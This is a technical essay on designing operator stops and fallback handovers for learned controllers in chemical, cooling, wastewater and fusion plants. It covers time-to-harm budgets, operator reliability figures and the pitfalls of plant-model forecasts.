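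An explosion at a Mitsui Chemicals plant in Japan in 2012 shows that leaving the fallback can be dangerous. After problems with the steam supply, an emergency shutdown replaced the reactor's air with nitrogen and turned on emergency cooling, while the stirrer continued to run. About 70 minutes later the temperature had not fallen, so staff released the shutdown system and returned to ordinary cooling water. The release also ended the nitrogen supply and stopped the stirrer. The upper part of the liquid had no cooling coil, and heat built up there while the lower part continued to cool. The reactor burst about an hour and a half after the release, killing one person and injuring 21. According to Hailwood, the single release undid several protections, including some unrelated to the cooling water. Software that returns a plant from its fallback should therefore show the operator everything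 that will change.

Distillation columns can also be dangerous when idle. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Safety Digest* describes one in Mississippi that had been shut down for five weeks in 2002 with 1,200 gallons of a reactive chemical inside. Steam leaking through closed manual valves slowly heated the chemical until it decomposed and exploded, injuring three workers.

The board also gives figures for the danger of start-ups and shutdowns in general. One industry estimate is that process accidents happen five times more often during start-up than during normal operation, but it is based on loss data published in 1992. Another, from Chemical Processing's *Tame Your Transient Operations* (2010), is that half of refinery incidents happen during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. The conference abstract *Performing HAZOP of Startup/Shutdown Procedures* (2013) gives about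 65 percent for start-up and shutdown. By contrast, a study in the *2022 Spring Meeting and 18th Global Congress on Process Safety Proceedings* found that 75 percent of the incidents it covered happened during routine operation.

These shares depend on which incidents the researchers collected, but they conflict less than they seem to, because plants spend most of their time in routine operation. If everything else took up 5 percent of the hours and accounted for a quarter of the incidents, incidents would be about six times as frequent per hour then as in routine operation. None of these figures gives the chance that a particular shutdown ends in an accident, which a designer needs to estimate the expected harm from a needless stop. They are still a good reason to keep the plant running after an operator stops the controller, wherever the fallback can hold it.

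### The rules for emergency stops

Clause 9.2.2 of IEC 60204-1, *Safety of machinery* (2016), defines three categories of stop. The drive maker JVL describes category 0 as the immediate removal of power from the parts that move the machine. In category 1, the power stays on until the machine has come to a controlled stop, and then goes off. According to *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the supplier wenglor, category 2 is a controlled stop that leaves the power on, and only categories 0 and 1 are permissible in an emergency. Designers choose between these two by assessing the risk. In a hot reactor, a category 0 stop that cuts power to the stirrer and cooling pump could cause the accident it was meant to prevent.

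An operator stop belongs to none of the three, because the machinery keeps running under another controller. Several rules in ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), ISO 13850, are still worth borrowing. An emergency stop must start with a single human action, be available at all times, and override the machine's other functions without impairing other protections. It stays in force until someone resets it by hand, and the reset must not start the machine. The stop must not create additional hazards, and designers may not substitute it for other safeguards. ISO also excludes machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

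The most demanding rule is that the decision to press an emergency stop must not require "the consideration of the resultant effects". An operator who stops a learned controller because of a forecast may have only a few minutes to decide. The operator will think about lost performance, but should not have to wonder whether the stop itself is dangerous. The designer has to settle that beforehand by checking that the fallback can take over safely from any state in which the operator might press the button. If it cannot take over safely from some states, the screen should warn the operator before the plant enters one of them.

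### How two cooling systems give back control

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a learned controller that Google has used to cool its data centres. Every five minutes, the controller reads thousands of sensors, predicts how possible actions would affect energy use and sends its choice to the data centre. The local control system checks each action against its own constraints before carrying it out. Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the plant then returns to the rules already installed on site. If the AI violates a safety constraint, the system switches automatically to a neutral state. The designers built both transfers to avoid sudden changes.

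An earlier version only made recommendations, which operators checked and carried out themselves, and they found that this took too much effort and supervision. Direct control cut the energy used per unit of cooling by about 12 percent at launch and around 30 percent nine months later, compared with performance before AI control. Google limited the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings for more safety. Such limits probably make a stop safer too, because they keep the plant closer to conditions that the on-site rules can handle.

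*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a related system, BCOOLER, in more detail. DeepMind and Google developed it and tested it with Trane, a supplier of building controls, on the chilled-water plants of a university and of a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, BCOOLER used a three-step process to choose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run.

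1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that respected fixed limits on the equipment.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use and 24 constrained measurements, such as water temperatures, over the next 15 minutes. BCOOLER discarded any combination likely to break a constraint, and left a wider margin where the networks disagreed.
3. It usually chose the remaining combination with the best predicted energy use, after a penalty for disagreement. Five percent of the time it tried a promising but less certain one, in order to learn.

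The fallback was the sequence of operations, a set of rules written by engineers that controlled the plant by default. BCOOLER took over only after an operator on Trane's side flipped a switch. Control returned to the rules automatically if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance, or if it found no valid action because of a software fault or conflicting constraints. The developers or Trane could also disable BCOOLER by hand if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations. After a manual stop, Trane had to flip the switch again before BCOOLER could resume.

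In three-month trials, BCOOLER used about 9 percent less energy than the rules at one site and 13 percent less at the other. A needless stop would therefore waste little energy, since the plant would use roughly 10 to 15 percent more for as long as the rules ran it. To compare the two fairly, the team alternated control between them each day and discarded the data from the two hours after each handover, so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's results. This alternation also tested the fallback dozens of times in varied weather.

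The automatic return depended on well-chosen constraints. Luo and colleagues had to enforce 59 constraints on actions as well as the 24 on measurements, and some combinations left BCOOLER with no allowed action. Some limits were so tight that the fallback rules broke them too. Handing control to a fallback that breaks the same limit does not help, so engineers should check that the fallback can stay within a limit before using that limit to trigger a handover.

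### A cheap, temporary stop

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that people avoid emergency stops because the interruption can be costly and the restart slow. Instead, they let a doubtful process continue or find an unofficial way around it. Herrmann proposes a button that temporarily interrupts the automation. The system stays active in the background and takes over again after a preset period or event, with a signal to the user.

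The main example is the automatic braking system in a truck. The system may brake unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway close in front, so some drivers turn it off and occasionally forget to turn it on again. With Herrmann's button, it would turn back on by itself. The argument is analytical, and Herrmann notes that no empirical studies have yet derived the requirements for such controls, so we don't yet know whether operators would use the button more readily or more wisely.

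The argument about cost applies well to a plant. An operator who knows that a needless stop costs little can act on a weaker suspicion, which should also raise the hit rate.

Automatic resumption is harder to justify in a plant than in the truck. The truck's braking system is there for safety, so a driver who forgets to turn it back on is in more danger. A plant usually runs a learned controller to improve performance, so forgetting to restart it loses money, but the fallback keeps the plant safe. If the reason for the stop remains, such as a faulty gauge or an unusual feed, automatic resumption brings back the harmful plan, perhaps while the operator is busy with the fault. Most plants would do better with a reminder and a new forecast after a set time, and a restart only when an authorised person chooses it.

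Herrmann's wider scheme also includes interventions that leave the automation running, such as temporarily changing a limit. The operator of the example column could cap the steam valve at 60 percent for an hour and keep most of the controller's benefit. But the controller may not have been trained with such a cap and could respond badly to it. Before the cap takes effect, the plant model should run a new forecast that includes it, which takes two minutes.

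### When nobody has practised the fallback

A fallback that worked well when engineers installed it can deteriorate while the learned controller runs the plant. Operators lose manual skill, as Bainbridge warned in 1983. *Tame Your Transient Operations* describes how retirements, more reliable units and longer intervals between major overhauls leave process plant operators with less experience of unusual conditions. They then depend more on written procedures in situations where the operator is often the main protection against an accident. A successful learned controller would reduce their experience further.

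Conventional loops can deteriorate too, as pumps wear, heat exchangers foul, and nobody notices that an idle loop needs retuning. A learned controller may also hide faults by adapting to them. Luo and colleagues found that BCOOLER had learned to correct for a chiller sensor that read 2°F higher than the main supply sensor, setting the chiller to 47°F to obtain water at the permitted maximum of 45°F. A fixed rule that set the chiller to 45°F would have produced water at 43°F, which wastes energy but does no harm. If the sensor had read low instead, the same rule would have let the water exceed the limit soon after a handover.

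Under the break-even rule, an unreliable fallback makes stops harder to justify. Suppose that on the example column one handover in fifty goes wrong and causes 500,000 dollars of damage. Every stop, justified or not, then costs an extra 10,000 dollars on average. A needless stop costs 30,000 dollars instead of 20,000, and a justified stop saves 490,000 dollars instead of 500,000. To break even, the stop would need one harmful plan for about every 229 harmless ones, instead of one for every 350.

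Regular practice is the obvious remedy, but an hour a week on the PID loops would cost the example column 20,000 dollars in lost performance. If one plan in a hundred is harmful, the operator stop gains about 420,000 dollars a week, so the practice is well worth the cost. If only one in a thousand is harmful and the operator judges only the forecasts that an automatic check flags, the gain is about 45,000 dollars a week, and the same practice would use up nearly half of it. In that case, the plant might run on the PID loops for an hour a month instead and do the rest of the training on a simulator.

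The Chemical Safety Board recommends that plants consider using simulators to train operators for abnormal situations during start-ups and shutdowns. One of its cases is a 2008 explosion at a Bayer CropScience unit in West Virginia, which killed two people while the unit was restarting with a new control system. Investigators found that operators had too little training on that system and that nobody had tested and calibrated the equipment before the restart. A plant with a learned controller already has a plant model that operators can practise on. They should rehearse taking over in the middle of an upset, with the valves wherever the controller last put them, because that is the handover they are likely to face and it is much harder than one from steady operation.

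## Is there time for a person to act?

Even a well-rehearsed handover fails if the operator starts it too late. Time to harm is the time from the controller's first harmful action to the point where nothing can prevent the damage any longer, and the fallback must have taken effect by then. Before that, the plant model has to compute the forecast, and the operator has to notice it, decide and press the button. The designer can write this as a budget:

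t(forecast) + t(notice) + t(decide) + t(act) + t(fallback) < time to harm.

### Adding up the minutes

Suppose the learned controller on the example column reacts badly to a change in the feed, and impure product will reach the storage tank 20 minutes after the controller's first bad move. The table gives invented times for a quiet shift and for an alarm flood. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) describes an alarm flood as more alarms than the operator can manage, for example over ten in ten minutes.

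| Step | Quiet shift (minutes) | Alarm flood (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| The plant model computes the forecast | 2 | 2 |
| The operator notices it | 3 | 3 |
| The operator decides | 5 | 10 |
| The operator presses the button | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The PID loops take effect | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 16.5 | 21.5 |
| Left over from 20 minutes | 3.5 | −1.5 |

On the quiet shift, the operator has 3.5 minutes to spare. During the flood, the stop comes 1.5 minutes too late, even if the operator notices the forecast as quickly as usual. The quiet-shift margin can also shrink to 1.5 minutes, because if the plant model has just started a forecast when the trouble begins, the next one starts up to two minutes later.

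An audible alert is probably the easiest way to save time. If it cut the time to notice a forecast from 3 minutes to 30 seconds, the total during the alarm flood would fall to 19 minutes, leaving just enough time for the stop to work. But every alert adds to the flood, so the software should sound one only for forecasts that might justify a stop.

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of help for operators on a simulated formaldehyde plant. The 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, were split into four groups. Software that detected faults early and suggested what to do shortened reaction times in the two simpler scenarios, but made no significant difference in the third, which included an alarm flood. Filtering out less important alarms did reduce errors in that scenario, so a plant may gain more from showing operators fewer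 alarms than from a better forecast display.

A forecast can also give the operator more time than an alarm can. If the feed will change at 10:30 and the plant model includes that schedule, a forecast at 10:02 may show the controller's bad response 28 minutes before it happens. The time budget should still cover disturbances that nobody predicted, because the forecast can't show the resulting problem until the disturbance has begun.

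The break-even rule should count a harmful plan as stopped only if the stop came in time, so late stops also reduce the value of the arrangement. If the operator recognises 70 percent of harmful plans but stops a third of those too late, the hit rate is about 47 percent. The arrangement then breaks even at one harmful plan for every 233 harmless ones, instead of one for every 350.

### Process safety time

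Process safety time is the established quantity closest to time to harm. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) quotes the definition from IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems. The standard defines process safety time as the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. With a learned controller, the period starts at the first harmful action instead, even though nothing may have broken.

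Akintoye and Harrow's own estimate starts the clock later, at the alarm:

process safety time = (value at which the hazard occurs − value at the alarm) / rate of change.

In one study of a xylene column, the high-pressure alarm was at 0.9 bar above atmospheric pressure and the design limit was 5.3 bar. If the pressure rose by 0.4 bar a minute (an invented rate), the operator would have 11 minutes after the alarm before it reached the limit. Real rates change as a fault develops, so the researchers checked their estimates with a dynamic simulation of the column.

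This difference in starting points can mislead a designer, because several minutes may pass between a failure and its alarm. In a podcast from the consultancy Kenexis (2025), a member of the IEC 61511 committee said that people often use the term wrongly, and that its definition only partly helps in deciding how fast equipment must respond. The committee was therefore adding a new term, maximum equipment response time.

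Engineers also leave a margin. A common rule of thumb is that an automatic safety function should need less than half the process safety time. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) says this rule appears to be a judgement about how much caution is appropriate. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) applies a similar rule to people. It usually allows the operator at most half the process safety time, and recommends that this allowance exceed 5 minutes for a response from the control room and 10 minutes for one out in the plant.

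The example column narrowly fails this test. On a quiet shift, the steps up to pressing the button take 10.5 minutes, more than half of the column's 20, and the PID loops have not corrected anything by then.

Some alarm guidance is stricter. Akintoye and Harrow cite the 2007 edition of EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of equipment users, which recommended giving operators at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to a safety alarm. EEMUA (2024) has since published a fourth edition. Akintoye and Harrow simulated a blocked vapour outlet, a loss of refrigerant and a falling liquid level on the xylene column. All three faults left operators well under 20 minutes to respond, so they concluded that an alarm could not count as effective safety protection against any of them.

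### How much credit an operator gets

Safety engineers usually assume that an operator fails to respond correctly to an alarm one time in ten. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers notes that this figure is based on a simple, well-documented action. Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, sets a boundary at the same level in *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*. If a company claims that an alarm and the operator's response reduce a risk more than tenfold, HSE treats them as a safety instrumented system, to which IEC 61511 applies. The guidance does not establish how reliable operators actually are.

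Bridges and colleagues accept the one-in-ten figure on expert judgement alone only under four conditions:

- the operator has at least 15 minutes to detect the problem, diagnose it and act;
- written criteria and instructions cover the response;
- one person can carry it out;
- the operator can tell whether it worked.

Otherwise the plant has to support the figure with a calculation or drills. On the example column, the forecast takes 2 of the 20 minutes and the PID loops need the last 6. That leaves the operator 12 minutes, so the plant would have to do the calculation or run the drills.

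They also give no credit for diagnosing a novel fault, even though unforeseen faults are the main reason for wanting an operator stop. To use the stop, the operator only has to judge that the learned controller's forecast is worse than the fallback's, which requires less than a full diagnosis. The operator then presses the same button whatever the fault. That may be easier than tracing the cause of an unfamiliar alarm, but a plant would have to test this before claiming any credit.

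The evidence behind these figures is limited. Bridges and colleagues usually allow 10 minutes for a decision in a complex unit and 5 in a simple one. They trace the 10 minutes to data that Swain published in 1983 on nuclear control rooms, which suggested a 90 percent chance of a correct diagnosis after 10 minutes and 99 percent after 40.

More direct evidence comes from drills at three chemical companies. Supervisors gave operators a card describing a critical alarm and timed their responses. In 98 drills, every operator responded correctly and in time. The average time for each task ranged from 2.2 to 7 minutes, against limits of 10 to 30 minutes. With no failures in 98 attempts, the failure rate is probably below about 3 percent, much lower than one in ten. But the card told operators about the alarm, so the drills did not test whether they would have noticed it. Each alarm also had a known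 correct response, whereas an operator looking at a forecast has to decide whether any response is needed.

Bridges and colleagues also use a formula for the effects of practice and time pressure. It multiplies a base error probability of 0.0008 by roughly (250/n)^0.6, where n is the number of times a year that an operator practises the response or performs it for real. Once a year gives about 0.022 if everything else is normal. When the time is barely adequate, about two thirds of what the task normally takes, the formula multiplies the result by ten. The probability rises to 0.22 and the response gets no credit. Monthly practice would lower it to about 0.05 under the same time pressure. The method draws partly on a nuclear one and partly on their consultancy's internal data, so the exact values are less reliable than the general pattern.

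### The nuclear thirty minutes

Nuclear regulators ask for much more time. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), says automatic systems should handle fast faults without human help for about 30 minutes. It quotes International Atomic Energy Agency guidance that gives 30 minutes as a possible minimum for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant. The Western European regulators' association also uses 30 minutes, but it counts from the event itself, whereas ONR counts from when the operator learns that a safety system is needed.

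ONR acknowledges that the 30 minutes does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. The reasoning is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they are stressed and face many alarms without a clear picture of the situation. The rule makes designers provide automatic systems large enough to cover that period. For simpler facilities with fewer possible faults, a company can argue for a shorter time.

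ONR gives the example of a crane driver, who is already controlling the load, can easily recognise the few possible faults, and always responds by stopping the crane. It may therefore be reasonable to assume that the driver will respond within 30 minutes. An operator stop is also one simple action, but the operator of a learned controller may have been doing something else for hours, and a forecast is usually less clear than the sight of a swinging load.

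The operator stop on the example column gives a person less time to act than any of these allowances. It can still be worth having to prevent impure product, where the break-even rule applies and a late stop costs money. For overpressure, the designer should rely on the automatic trip and give the operator stop no credit. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes HSE's 1997 advice that the ultimate safety of a plant should not depend on an operator's response to a control-system alarm.

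### Fast and slow processes

Some processes leave no time for an operator to stop the controller. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a learned controller to keep the plasma in a Chinese fusion device at the right height. The controller acts 10,000 times a second. Without control, any vertical displacement grows exponentially. Instabilities in such plasmas can grow within milliseconds, according to *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025).

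In one experiment on the Chinese device, the learned controller ran for 200 milliseconds. It held the plasma steady for the first 100. Then the plasma current began to fall, which took the plasma away from the conditions the controller had learned to handle, and it drifted and oscillated. The second 100 milliseconds contained about 1,000 control steps but was too short for a person to intervene.

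Xing and colleagues set the learned controller's start and stop times in advance, and the ordinary controller took over at the stop time. The plasma also moved a lot after the handover, so an earlier handover might not have helped. With a process this fast, people have to decide from simulations before the run whether to use the learned controller and for how long.

A chiller plant like the ones BCOOLER controlled receives new settings every five minutes, as does the example column. If an operator needs 10.5 minutes to stop the controller after a bad move, the controller makes two more moves first. In a chiller plant, whether those moves matter depends on how quickly the water warms and what it cools. An office can probably tolerate being warm for 15 minutes better than a server room can.

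Product purity in a distillation column often changes slowly, but as the xylene column shows, a fault in the same equipment can become dangerous much faster. Designers should therefore work out the time to harm for each kind of fault. An operator may have time to stop the controller when impurity rises, but the same column may still need an automatic trip for high pressure.

### When the budget fails

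If the steps take too long, the designer can delay the controller's moves until someone has reviewed them. On a quiet shift, a delay of 10.5 minutes would let the operator of the example column cancel a bad move before it reached the valves, and the PID loops would have nothing to correct. During the alarm flood, the delay would have to be 15.5 minutes.

The disadvantage of delaying every move is that the controller would act on old measurements. That matters little for a planned change of product, but after a sudden change in the feed, the delay could do more harm than the controller. It could also make the controller overcorrect, because the effects of its earlier moves would not yet appear in the measurements. Engineers can reduce both problems by delaying only large or unusual moves, and they should train and test the controller with the delay in place.

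Another option is to let an automatic limit act first and have the operator release it. On the example column, software could hand the valves to the PID loops as soon as a forecast showed impure product. Only the time spent computing the forecast and waiting for the loops, 8 minutes in total, would then count against the time to harm, and the operator could take as long as necessary to decide whether to give control back to the learned controller. A limit on a measured value needs no plant model and can act even faster once the measurement reaches it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2008) gives the example of closing a valve within 5 seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 100 bar.

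An automatic limit also increases the time spent on the fallback. In the earlier example of an automatic check, with one harmful plan in a thousand, having the operator judge only the flagged plans gained 265 dollars per forecast. That assumes the learned controller keeps running during the review and the operator always finishes in time. If the PID loops run the column during a ten-minute review, and the operator judges equally well, the gain falls to about 107 dollars, because every harmless plan the check flags now costs at least 3,300 dollars in lost performance.

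A slower review would reduce the gain further, but it would not make a stop come too late, because the PID loops would already be controlling the valves. With a ten-minute review, the two arrangements are equally good if about half of the operator's stops would come too late without the automatic limit. If more than that would, the automatic limit is better.

The operator must be able to release this limit because a limit can be badly placed, as one was on Rosenthal's simulated column. For the safety system, however, ONR expects operators to be able to start an action early but not to cancel a correct one while the plant still needs it. The release button should therefore return control to the learned controller without disabling any safety trip.

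Limiting the size of each move the controller can make lengthens the time to harm. Suppose the bad move on the example column opens the steam valve by 15 points at once. If the software allowed only 5 points per move, the valve would not open that far until the third move, ten minutes after the first. The time to harm would then be between 20 and 30 minutes, and the plant model could estimate it more closely. An extension of just over 1.5 minutes would be enough for the stop to work during the alarm flood.

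A slower controller is also worse at correcting disturbances. Engineers can reduce this problem by restricting only the risky direction, for instance by letting the controller close the steam valve quickly but open it only slowly. Limiting the controller's speed works when its own moves are the danger, but it would make matters worse for the plasma, which becomes unstable unless the controller keeps acting quickly.

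### When nobody answers

If the software prompts the operator to review a forecast, the designer also has to decide what the software does if the operator doesn't respond. The operator may agree with the controller, but may also be busy, out of the room or unaware of the request, so the software should not count a missing response as approval. It can let the learned controller continue, hold the valves where they are, or switch to the fallback.

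The cheapest choice depends on how often a flagged plan is harmful. The costs below are for the example column with the same automatic check.

| Share of all plans that are harmful | Share of flagged plans that are harmful | Average cost of continuing | Average cost of an hour on the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | $8,800 | $19,600 |
| 1% | 15% | $77,000 | $17,000 |

With the more reliable controller, continuing costs less than spending the whole hour on the fallback. But switching to the fallback costs less if someone reviews the plan within about 27 minutes and correctly restarts the learned controller when the plan is harmless. With the less reliable controller, the fallback is clearly the better default.

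Holding the valves in place for a few minutes does little harm and gives the operator time to respond. It works best before the controller's first bad move, because a later hold keeps the valves where that move put them.

A designer can also combine these defaults with a deadline. The PID loops on the example column need 6 of the 20 minutes, so the last useful moment to switch is 14 minutes after the first bad move. The software could let the learned controller continue until minute 12, then hand over to the PID loops if the operator had not answered. During the alarm flood, the operator would have pressed the button at 15.5 minutes, too late to keep impure product out of the tank, but the software would already have switched in time to prevent this.

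The deadline depends on a forecast of when the harm will occur, so it needs a margin for error. If the plant is heading for a state that the fallback cannot handle, the software must switch to the fallback before the plant gets there, even if that leaves the operator less time to answer. Operators who know about the timer may start leaving doubtful cases to it. The plant would then spend more hours on the fallback than necessary. On the example column, those extra hours cost far less than a tank of impure product.

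## What the simulation can show, and how it misleads

The plant model must be roughly right about the next hour if operators are to act on its forecasts or software is to use them to set deadlines. The model can be wrong about the plant's present state, how the plant responds to the controller, or what will arrive in the feed. It can be accurate about one of these and wrong about another, so each needs a separate check.

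### How a forecast is made

The plant model starts by estimating the present state of the plant, much of which no gauge measures. A Kalman filter does this by comparing the model's prediction with each new measurement and moving the estimate part of the way towards it. If the model predicts x and the gauge reads d, the new estimate is

x + K·(d − x), where K = P / (P + R).

P is the variance of the model's prediction and R is the variance of the gauge's noise. Suppose the model of the example column predicts 90.0°C at some height with a variance of 1, and a gauge whose noise has a variance of 0.25 reads 91.0°C. K is then 0.8, and the estimate becomes 90.8°C.

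An ensemble Kalman filter runs perhaps 20 copies of the model from slightly different states and estimates P from their spread. The copies also show which quantities move together. If the hotter copies tend to have less pure product, the filter also lowers its purity estimate when the temperature reading is high. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (Lim, Pylorof and colleagues, 2025) used this method on a simulated nuclear reactor cooled by molten salt. The plant model tracked 42 quantities, and the filter corrected it using measurements of only one, the reactor's power.

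Correcting the state with measurements leaves the model's own errors in place. The reactor model tended to predict too much power, so each measurement pulled the estimate back down, and then it drifted up again. The results improved when the filter also adjusted a few of the model's 500 or so parameters. Model error matters more for a forecast than for monitoring, because a forecast has no new measurements to correct it and the error can grow for the whole hour.

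In the second step, the plant model and a copy of the controller take turns to the end of the forecast period, with some assumption about the feed. The third step adds a range of uncertainty. The software can repeat the forecast with different starting states, models or feeds and display the spread. BCOOLER's ten neural networks served this purpose, and it accepted a setting only if

μ + α·σ ≤ limit,

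where μ is the networks' average prediction, σ is the standard deviation between them and α sets the caution.

This kind of spread can be too narrow. The ten networks shared one design and one set of data, so an omission in the data could lead them all to the same wrong answer. Lim and colleagues note that an ensemble with too few copies also understates uncertainty. A plant can check the range by counting how often it contains the actual result. A 95 percent range should do so in about 95 of 100 separate forecasts, and if it does so in only 80, engineers should widen it.

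### A simulator for a wastewater plant

Simethy and colleagues built a simulator for comparing aeration plans using a model that learned from ordinary plant records. The records cover two years at the Avedøre works near Copenhagen, which serves the equivalent of 350,000 people. Measurements came at intervals of 1 to 20 minutes, and 43 percent of the values were missing. The simulator estimates the plant's state from the last 512 time steps, then predicts the next 1,000, about 33 hours, in 1.2 seconds on one processor.

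Over 10,000 test periods, the simulator's typical (root-mean-square) error was 0.82 milligrams per litre for ammonium, which normally ranges from 0.1 to 12. The error for dissolved oxygen was smaller, at 0.27, but was a larger share of its normal range of 0.5 to 2. In a sample of 64 periods, the simulator predicted ammonium, nitrate and oxygen over the full 33 hours better than assuming that nothing would change, but not nitrous oxide or suspended solids. A predicted rise in nitrous oxide would give an operator little reason to stop a controller, so a display should mark such predictions as unreliable or leave them out.

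Errors in live use would probably be larger. The researchers could test only the 4.4 percent of candidate periods that had complete measurements for all 1,000 steps. They also gave the simulator the actual future inflow and temperature, whereas an operator would have only predictions.

A model can also miss rare events and still have a low average error. One simplified version of the simulator, which assumed that errors follow a normal distribution, predicted almost no nitrous oxide at any time. Because about a third of the readings were zero, its average error for that gas was lower than the full simulator's, even though it badly underestimated a real rise. Harmful plans are rare too. In the example column for p = 1 percent, a model that never predicted harm would be right 99 times in 100. A designer should therefore check how the model performed in the hours when something went wrong.

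Simethy and colleagues also used the simulator to rank eight control plans. Ammonium counted for 40 percent of the score, nitrous oxide for 25 percent, keeping oxygen in its band for 20 percent, and staying close to the plan the plant had actually followed for 15 percent. A plan with smoother oxygen setpoints came first, and the plant's actual plan came fifth. The simulator could not usefully predict nitrous oxide, which made up a quarter of the score, although the winning plan also had the lowest predicted ammonium. The researchers present the simulator as a way to screen plans before a shift, with an operator reviewing the results. They have tested it at only one plant.

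### When the forecast repeats the controller's mistake

Engineers often train a learned controller on a plant model, and reusing that model for the forecast takes the least work. The controller and the forecast then share the model's errors. If the model underestimates how fast a temperature rises, the controller learns to run too close to the limit, and the forecast shows the temperature staying safely below it. Similarly, the pendulum controller trained without friction worked in simulation and failed on the real cart.

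Training makes the problem worse because it searches for plans that look good on the model. Suppose training compares 100 equally good plans for the example column, and the model's errors in valuing them are unrelated and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5,000 dollars. On average, the plan that looks best will appear about 12,500 dollars better than it is. A forecast from the same model repeats that error. A second model whose errors are unrelated to the first's would, on average, show the plan's true value.

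In Lim and colleagues' reactor, a learned controller trained on data from a fast, approximate model of the reactor chooses the power schedule, and a separate program uses the same model to check the schedule against limits. In one demonstration, the program adjusted a requested schedule until the fast model predicted a coolant temperature below the 890 kelvin limit. When the researchers ran the adjusted schedule on a detailed physics simulator, which stood in for the real plant, the temperature exceeded the limit. The fast model had slightly underpredicted the temperature while the power was changing.

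A user had requested that schedule, so the demonstration shows an error in the check, not a controller exploiting one. It also shows why a low average error gives little assurance. Over a simulated year, the fast model's average error in power was below 1 percent, but the largest errors came during changes of power, when the plant is more likely to approach a limit.

Two plant models can't be completely independent if they rely on readings from the same gauges. But engineers can build the second one differently, for instance from mass and energy balances if the first is a neural network, and fit it to data the controller wasn't trained on. It also helps if different people build it, since the first team may not realise what it left out.

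Recording both models' forecasts would show whether they miss the same harmful plans. If each misses 30 percent and their errors are unrelated, only 9 percent of harmful plans will get past both. If their errors are identical, 30 percent will, and the second model adds nothing. Lim and colleagues' detailed simulator runs too slowly for live use, but one like it could still check a sample of the day's plans overnight.

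Shared errors reduce the hit rate, because the operator cannot recognise a harmful plan that looks good on the screen. If these errors cause the operator of the example column to miss half of the harmful plans they would otherwise have stopped, the hit rate falls from 0.7 to 0.35. The stop then breaks even at one harmful plan for every 175 harmless ones, instead of one for every 350.

### When the model ignores the controller

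A model can predict a plant's behavior well without having learned how the controller's actions affect it. Luo and colleagues discovered this while developing BCOOLER, after training networks on less than a year of records from plants run by fixed rules. The rules hardly varied many of the settings, so the networks could predict well from the state of the plant alone. When the developers changed the settings in the input, the predictions stayed the same. The average error on past records had not revealed the problem.

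With an operator stop, such a model would produce almost the same forecast for the learned controller and the fallback, so the operator would never see a reason to choose one over the other.

Luo and colleagues caught the fault with sensitivity tests. Each test took a recorded state, changed one setting, left everything else alone and compared the predicted change with the one that engineers expected. For example, their records showed that two chillers used more energy than one when the building needed about 200 tons of cooling, but less when it needed 800. (A ton of cooling is about 3.5 kilowatts.) A model that predicted the same energy use for one chiller and two would fail. The team built a few dozen of these relationships from expert knowledge and past data, then combined them into one score:

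score = average of |predicted change − expected change| / scale,

where the scale makes different relationships comparable. This score became the main test for deploying a new model.

To improve the model, the team cut the inputs from 176 available measurements to 50 and let different predictions use different inputs. They also trained it only on data that BCOOLER had produced while running the plant, although the fixed rules had produced about ten times as much. The team accepted some input changes even though they increased the model's average error. A model could be better for choosing actions but less accurate by this usual measure.

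A simulator can also get the direction of an effect wrong. Bacteria need oxygen to convert ammonium to nitrate, so more oxygen should normally reduce ammonium. In the wastewater simulator, raising the oxygen setpoint by 0.2 milligrams per litre increased predicted ammonium by up to 1.4, and lowering it reduced ammonium by up to 2.3. Simethy and colleagues note that the effect of aeration varies between phases of treatment, and describe these responses as learned associations that may not be causal.

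Such an association could appear in the records if the plant raises its oxygen setpoint when ammonium is high. The simulation also held the blower airflow at its recorded value, although a higher setpoint would normally call for more air. An operator who used a model like this to compare a controller with a fallback might stop the one that was doing better. The best check is a small deliberate change on the real plant. On the example column, an engineer could open the steam valve by two points during steady operation and compare the response with the model's prediction.

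### When the plant changes

A model that passes these tests can still go out of date. In the chiller plants that BCOOLER controlled, scale and dirt reduced the chillers' performance over months or years, and cleaning restored it at once. Temperature readings drifted, then jumped when someone recalibrated the sensors. The software that carried out BCOOLER's commands also changed several times during the trials. BCOOLER retrained its networks every day on all the data collected so far. Simethy and colleagues' simulator does not model gradual change and would need periodic retraining. A training run takes only 6.5 minutes, but collecting enough data from the changed plant would take much longer.

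Engineers can check the simulation by storing every forecast and comparing it with what happened. An error that keeps the same sign for days suggests that the equipment or a gauge has changed. After a major repair, engineers should look at the new errors separately, because a year of good earlier forecasts could hide a week of bad new ones.

When an operator stops the controller, though, the forecast can't be checked against the measurements, because it described what would have happened if the controller had kept running. These are the forecasts that most need checking. An engineer can still test the plant model by rerunning it from the same starting state with the actual valve movements, including those of the fallback, and comparing the result with the measurements. This does not test the prediction of the controller's next moves.

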